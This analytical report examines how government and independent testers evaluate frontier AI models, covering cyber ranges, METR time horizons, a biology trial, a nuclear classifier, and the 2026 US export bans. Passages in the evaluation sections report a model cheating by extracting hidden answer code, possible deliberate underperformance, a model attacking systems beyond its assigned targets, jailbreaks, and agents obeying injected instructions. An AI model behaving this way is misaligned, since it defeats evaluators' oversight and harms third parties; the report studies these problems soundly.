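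Testers then need a safe way to simulate the harm, because they cannot let a model attack a real bank. UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The designers had to know how real intrusions unfold, which many AI engineers do not. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, they left out active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alarm.

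Biologists cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had beginners try to produce one that is not known to cause disease. Biologists were needed to judge which laboratory skills both tasks require.

For automated research, the best evidence is inside the company. Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November 2026 METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The doubling in Anthropic's threshold falls well within that range, so the estimate could not by itself settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

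### Getting the model and its best performance

Only a model's developer can supply a version with fewer safeguards, unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download and modify. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the software that runs it.

Testers also need to know which version they have. UK AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which did better on the same tests. Testers can address this by testing repeatedly while the company is still building the model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company gave both governments' testers access at various stages of development.

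A model can also look weak because a tester stopped it too soon. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and every test limits how many the model may use. For one set of short cyber tasks, UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the models can do. On The Last Ones, it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

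Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73 million tokens to take over the institute's hardest simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute would almost certainly have recorded a failure every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

Good elicitation takes practice as well as computing power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that lets it use tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then start the main test, running each task six times. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because the equipment breaks down and staff have to restart runs. A developer starts with months of experience with its own model, but testers who work with several companies'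 models can close some of that gap.

### What ten attempts can show

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute reported that the newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. The success rate doubled, but ten attempts per version are too few to show that the model became twice as good.

A model's true success rate is the rate testers would see if they could run the test many thousands of times. For the April result of 3 successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of about 7% would succeed 3 or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of about 65% would succeed 3 or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

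The two intervals overlap a great deal. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split the 9 successes in their 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. Still, the newer version was quite likely better, since it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it.

A regulator might set a threshold at success in half of all attempts. Neither 3 nor 6 successes in ten attempts would show whether Mythos Preview was above or below that threshold, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed 3 times or fewer about 17% of the time, and 6 times or more about 38% of the time.

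Small samples are just as unreliable for ranking companies. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10, which put GPT-5.5 level with the first version of Mythos Preview.

Failures can also mislead. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so a tester who saw ten failures could easily conclude that it can't do the task.

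If the threshold is completing the attack at all, one success is enough, and Mythos Preview has crossed that threshold. A low success rate may also be all an attacker needs. At 7%, someone who could try 20 times would have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the defenders.

With about a hundred attempts, testers could estimate the success rate to within roughly ten percentage points. This need not cost much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder network cost $168, so a hundred runs would cost around $17,000. Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps a model completes. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

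But a hundred attempts on one network would still test only one network, and the confidence interval does not account for how results might differ on others. METR's figures show how much the choice of task can matter. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester who happened to choose one task from the first group could have repeated it a thousand times and concluded that GPT-5 never failed.

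### Skilled people as the measure

Testers judge how hard a task is by how long skilled people take to do it. METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR measures human times by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert would on the same work in a familiar job.

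UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those. The longest tasks matter most for judging the newest models, but they are the most expensive to time, because someone has to pay a specialist for a day's work that may end in failure.

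Many people worry that a model could guide a beginner through biological weapons work that used to require a specialist. The useful comparison is therefore between beginners with a model and beginners without one.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong and colleagues made this comparison in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without language models. Both groups had safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but nobody taught them the biology. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

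The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the participants with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three parts, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the other group.

These figures do not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group would finish. They calculated that, because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

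The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks, which also included measuring liquids and measuring genetic material. They estimated that access to the models multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although the researchers put the probability that they helped at about 85%. Participants with models also tended to get further before they got stuck. A larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

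In December 2025 the UK government made a stronger claim. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. The trial supports this claim best for growing cells, where 69% of the participants with models succeeded, against 55% of the others, but even that difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Helping a beginner with one procedure is also much less than helping them through the whole sequence.

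By December 2026 the trial's models were old. Participants could use the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic each released during the eight weeks, but the results appeared six months after the trial ended. The models' safety filters were off, but the participants were not very good at getting the most out of them. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. A practised user with a 2026 model might well do better. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so a beginner acting alone would have faced more obstacles. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

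A trial like this one depends more on biologists, statisticians and a secure laboratory than on people who can build AI. It also requires funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund this trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

### Nuclear secrets

For nuclear weapons, the government's help is indispensable because the facts needed to mark a model's answers are secret.

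In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

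After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Its staff wrote the list so that they could share it without revealing more sensitive secrets. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that separates the two kinds of conversation.

The NNSA could not show Anthropic everything it knew, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So the company used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA then checked the results.

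Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These percentages imply that only about a quarter of the prompts, or around 80, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still have about a 20% chance of flagging none of the 80. Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic corrected these errors by having another system review several flagged conversations together.

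The classifier also missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Someone who keeps rewording a request may therefore eventually get one past it.

A classifier's score measures how well a safeguard works, not how much the model knows about weapons. The NNSA's own tests of the model provide direct evidence of that knowledge, but outside scientists cannot check them because they took place in a top secret environment.

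### From a test to the real world

In cybersecurity, outsiders can follow more of the reasoning. UK AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong defences and no planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

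Two models solved the simulation the first time the institute used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that it was able to finish. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with so few runs, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates start at about 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra, so luck explains very little of the result.

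It is much less clear what the result means for a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms, and the institute had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services. A router fault also let the models reach internal systems that should have been inaccessible at the start. The institute missed the fault when it checked the network, so even specialists did not fully understand the test they had built.

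The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software or a human helper might well have improved the models' performance. But even a model more capable than the test showed can still fail against a company whose security staff notice the attack.

The NCSC, which knows more about real networks than an AI company does, was cautious about the result. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports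 him saying that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

Some people would rather judge the danger by what happens after a release. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It says sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is some evidence that the tests overstate the danger, but the developer's safeguards may have worked, or criminals may have been slow to learn what the model could do.

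In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in messy everyday research than METR's measurements suggest. This evidence is highly relevant to a threshold for automated research, which depends on what models do reliably in ordinary work. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can discard failed attempts and needs to succeed only once.

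### When the tests stop working

To calculate a time horizon, METR plots how often a model succeeds against how long each task takes people, fits an S-shaped curve, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes nearly all the one-hour tasks and almost none of the 20-hour ones, the curve must fall somewhere in between, and METR can estimate where. But if the model completes nearly every task, the results no longer show where the curve starts to fall, and researchers call the test saturated.

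In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours (METR, 2026). Only five were as long as 16 hours, according to The Decoder. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. UK AISI had the same trouble with its short cyber tasks. With no limit on tokens, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon at all.

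GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating more than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons depending on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
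| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of what the model could do. It still had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, and it concluded that the model had not. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended more on METR's judgement and OpenAI's figures than on METR's own test.

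Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score could mean that a model is weak or that it is hiding its ability. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A year earlier, METR had concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately, based on an AI review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Outsiders who see only a model's answers would find it much harder to rule out deliberate underperformance.

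METR took some comfort from OpenAI having caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misconduct. If later models misbehave much less, METR says it might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks testing a model before release cannot show outsiders whether this has happened, and that they would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

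Testers can repair a saturated test by adding harder tasks. METR's newest results, published on 20 November, come from a new collection with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

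No program can reliably mark an open-ended task like that one, so METR's researchers scored the designs themselves. Harder tests will therefore take more time from researchers, who are already scarce. UK AISI is planning a new version of Zero Energy without the router fault, with some runs starting outside the network and others inside. The existing version took five months to build, while testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it in November took UK AISI only four days.

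## What government AI evaluators know and how much their findings count

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on Zero Energy and learned things about them that Britain's cyber defence agency could use, though they had not built any of the models and their government had not paid for them. This counts against the claim that a state has no good way to understand a technology it does not fund. But testers improve oversight only if decision-makers use their findings. In June 2026 the American government restricted three frontier models with little apparent help from its own testers.

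### Hiring people who have built models

Governments got much of their knowledge by hiring people from AI companies. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US centre, had led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models do what people intend. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few hires therefore gave both governments some contributory expertise.

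Knowledge gained by working at an AI company goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so his knowledge of 2026 models must have come largely from testing them and talking to their developers. A government that hires engineers still needs the companies to give them access to models and developers.

Engineers can also return to industry. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*. He still appears critical of the industry. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes his view that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But by November Patel was describing Christiano's government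 post as a previous job, and the centre had lost one of its best-known experts.

### Budgets, pay and powers

Comparisons of the British and American budgets appear to conflict. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had almost six times the funding of CAISI, as the American centre was then called. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the British budget at about eight times the American one.

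The Associated Press and Transformer disagree mainly about what to count as American funding. The Associated Press counts the $10 million a year that Congress gives the centre. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, to reach about $15 million for 2026. The two outlets roughly agree about the UK, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. In 2025 the British institute reported funding of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the American centre can rely on, because the loan runs out.

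| | UK AISI | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year (2025) | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million a year from a two-year loan | Part of the European Commission's budget; about €9 million of outside testing work advertised in 2025 |
| Staff | More than three times the American centre's | The smaller of the two testing institutes | More than 125 in 2025, many of them working on other AI policy |
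| Top pay for technical staff | About £145,000 in 2025 advertisements | Just under $200,000 on ordinary federal scales | Commission pay scales |
| Access to models | Voluntary, often before release | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand it by law |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can restrict a model's access to the EU market |

At $1.33 to the pound, the highest British salary is about $193,000, almost the same as the American ceiling. AI companies can pay senior researchers several times as much, so pay limits make recruitment hard in both countries. The British institute's larger budget is a better explanation than pay limits for why it has so many more people.

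The European AI Office has the strongest powers of the three and probably the least practice at testing. Under the AI Act, it can test a model through the developer's own interface or ask for the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. But by late November the Office had published no test of a frontier model comparable to the British ones.

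### The American agreements

The American centre, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gets its access through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the latest ones, from May 2026, which cover joint research and testing before and after release. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

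By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. Some were of advanced models that the public had not seen. The staff were therefore busy and companies were giving them access to models, but outsiders cannot judge the quality of the work because the centre did not publish most of it.

Confidentiality also limits what the companies will share. In March the centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate a system while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). If this works, a company would have less reason to keep testers away from commercially sensitive material.

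### What the testers found

Both institutes have found flaws that developers missed. In 2025 American testers discovered two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI credited the centre and said it had fixed the problem within one business day. The same year, Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a way past its safeguards, and that it had redesigned part of them as a result.

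In December 2025 UK AISI reported that it had found a jailbreak, a general method of getting round safeguards, for every system it had tested. Jailbreaks had become harder to find, though. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

In September 2026 the institute published results from testing a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, attacked systems outside its assigned targets through software they depended on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. These rates do not predict how often the released product would misbehave, because it has filters. But real agents had broken into other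 organisations' systems that summer, so it was useful to know that the newer model's rate was more than four times as high.

OpenAI started releasing Astra more than three weeks before this result appeared. The company may well have seen the result sooner and acted on it, but customers deciding whether to trust the model could not see it until then.

UK AISI seems to have contributed more than its American counterpart, CAISI, in 2026. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison is suggestive, but companies choose what to include in those reports and could not describe classified findings in them. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that its staff could find such flaws when they had the chance.

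### The ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos for the general public, with extra safeguards to stop it carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

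Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why these models were dangerous, and the explanation emerged gradually. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported for CNN that a trusted partner of the government had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon stood to lose money from a ban, so it had little reason to invent the problem.

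Anthropic accepted that a weakness existed but disputed its importance, calling the jailbreak narrow and saying other public models had similar ones. It argued that the government would stop nearly all new releases if it applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, having filed to sell shares a few weeks earlier. But UK AISI's testers had found a jailbreak in every system they tried, which supports part of Anthropic's argument. An official can learn very little from the existence of a jailbreak alone, and also needs to know how much skill the method takes, how much of Mythos's ability it unlocks, and whether a criminal could get the same help from another model.

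Government testers could have investigated all of this. Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model a few days before the ban, and that its director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. The administration has not published any comparison by CAISI of the jailbreak with those for rival models.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, but it played only a minor part in the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.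 Business Standard also reports a meeting that day at the Commerce Department between Anthropic's engineers and officials, but Transformer's account of who had influence has no second source.

The administration reversed itself in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Customers abroad could use Fable again from the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

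In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and future releases. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) summarises these terms from a letter that Reuters saw. They are very general and do not explain why Fable was too dangerous on 12 June but acceptable 18 days later. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That analysis may have been thorough, but nobody outside the talks can check it.

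Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access. Much of the inside account comes from this one outlet, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety research. Gold's reporting agrees with its broader point that the government had no consistent procedure for such decisions.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to an Axios report cited in Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026), which draws on The Information, names the same two offices and puts the number of early customers at around 20.

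OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was limiting the release of its next model at the government's request. Gold (2026) reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer". The request was not an order, but it came two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, so OpenAI would have known what the government could do if it refused.

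The main evidence that outsiders heard about was a comparison with Mythos. CNN's source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with it. OpenAI had briefed the White House on the model's abilities. The company also said that GPT-5.6 stayed below its highest danger threshold for cyberattacks, after tests that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips and evaluations by outside experts.

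At $2 an hour, a low rental price for such chips, those tests of a single model would have cost $1.4 million, about a seventh of CAISI's annual appropriation. The centre could not test every model from five developers on that scale, so it would have to choose a few tests carefully and check how the developers had run the rest.

Lutnick wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve GPT-5.6 before a wider release, according to Axios. The administration eventually approved it, with CAISI again playing a minor role, Transformer reports. No official has published the evidence for either the delay or the approval.

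Companies could not tell which part of the government was in charge, since the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic and the White House against OpenAI. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers. Brad Carson, who runs a political fund that supports AI safety, told CNN that the government was right to recall dangerous models but that its approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". Carson's complaint was much the same as Altman's, though he does not share a company's commercial motive for objecting to delay.

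The officials may have been right about the danger, and even a short delay gave defenders more time to patch software flaws. But the government had competent testers and still made its biggest interventions in AI so far without showing that the testers' results had affected either decision.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June was supposed to provide a procedure for such cases. But officials improvised, because neither the secret cyber tests nor the scheme to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners got it was ready when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ten days later.

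The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the agency's test is badly designed, no outside expert can notice. The order also has no public criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, even though those partners get powerful defensive tools before their competitors.

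The proposed remedy is to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. The Defense Department already pays these centres, and their agreements restrict work for others, so they would not depend on AI developers for money. One such centre, the Aerospace Corporation, took over supervising missile contractors in 1960. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. However, the extra check would take time, and 30 days is already short.

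Jake Taylor, who set up the US centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, would go further and make the tests public (Taylor 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). He thinks the ability to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do, and wants standard tests that anyone can interpret. Public tests would let other scientists find mistakes like the router fault in Zero Energy. But developers could train their models to pass them, and a detailed cyber test might help attackers. A government could reduce both problems by publishing its methods and overall results while keeping the individual tasks secret.

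The order's tests also leave out biological weapons and loss of control. CAISI's agreements are broader, but they give the centre no say over a release.

### Three leaders in a year

CAISI was losing leaders while these decisions were being made. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run it. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic. The Associated Press confirms, without naming him, that a director was hired and fired within days that month.

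Burns had the technical background the centre needed, which he had acquired at one of the companies it tests. Any government that hires from such a small industry will face this problem. An administration could reasonably worry that a director might favour his former employer, in this case Anthropic, but it could deal with that by keeping him out of decisions about the company. Dismissing him sent a discouraging message to other engineers who might have considered a government job.

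Fall took over, then resigned in July. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that his departure left the centre without a permanent head. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason for it. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements, also without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Earlier reports had been useful. One from September 2025 found that software agents based on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. In August members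 of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

Keeping some results secret may be justified, since criminals could learn what to try from a report on Mythos. But a total halt also hides results that would embarrass a company or the administration, and it makes the centre's work harder to use, because a bank or a state regulator cannot act on findings it never sees.

Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI* mentions that Trump signed an order in September requiring the executive branch to say "super intelligence". That autumn, CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name does not seem to have changed the centre's powers. Its first name change, in 2025, had dropped the word "safety".

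### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report based on The Information. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press cited two former officials who said CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

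The case for the move is that testers have more influence when they work near decision-makers. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed. The events of June partly support that claim, because CAISI apparently had test results before the ban and still had little effect on it. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press also thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

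Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress an inconvenient finding. The two White House offices that would supervise the testers also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so they would be overseeing evidence about their own decisions. Informal reporting lines make this worse, because Congress and the courts would struggle to establish who gave the testers which instructions. The quick removal of Burns gives the worry some basis.

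Moving closer to power also helps only if the people in power can follow the technical argument. Cairncross was a lawyer and former Republican Party executive. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026) quotes his written admission to the Senate that he did not have "a technical cybersecurity background". He had promised to rely on specialists, which could have worked well if they were good and he listened to them. According to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*, people around him felt that his work helping to draft Executive Order 14409 exposed gaps in his understanding.

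Cairncross lost his post on 19 November, days after technology failures disrupted air travel and banking. Trump said he "didn't think that person was good enough", but someone close to Cairncross said he had resigned. His temporary replacement, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer and has held senior technology and security jobs at large companies. Her background may make it easier for the testers to explain results to that office. But the arrangement had depended on a single official, and he left within weeks of the plan becoming public.

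The British institute's record suggests that evaluators can work closely with government and still publish their findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. According to Transformer, it has more influence across government than CAISI, though it has no regulatory powers either. It has kept publishing, including results that were awkward for OpenAI. It is less clear that any British decision about a model has depended on its findings, since no British law lets ministers hold back a release. Its main influence has probably been on the developers, who fix the flaws it reports.

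CAISSI's role in the White House Accord is uncertain too. Officials met the companies that had signed it on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the reported deadlines applies to the government's testers. A month earlier, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn had asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what part government testing would play if companies chose their own evaluators.

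### Money and a legal footing

CAISI exists at the discretion of the administration. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted something closer to the $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act, but a House rule kept bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

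Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do what it does now "a little bit better, and a little bit more". Even then, its budget would be less than a quarter of the British institute's. A permanent legal basis might matter more than the extra money, because engineers deciding whether to leave well-paid jobs would know that the centre could not simply be shut down.

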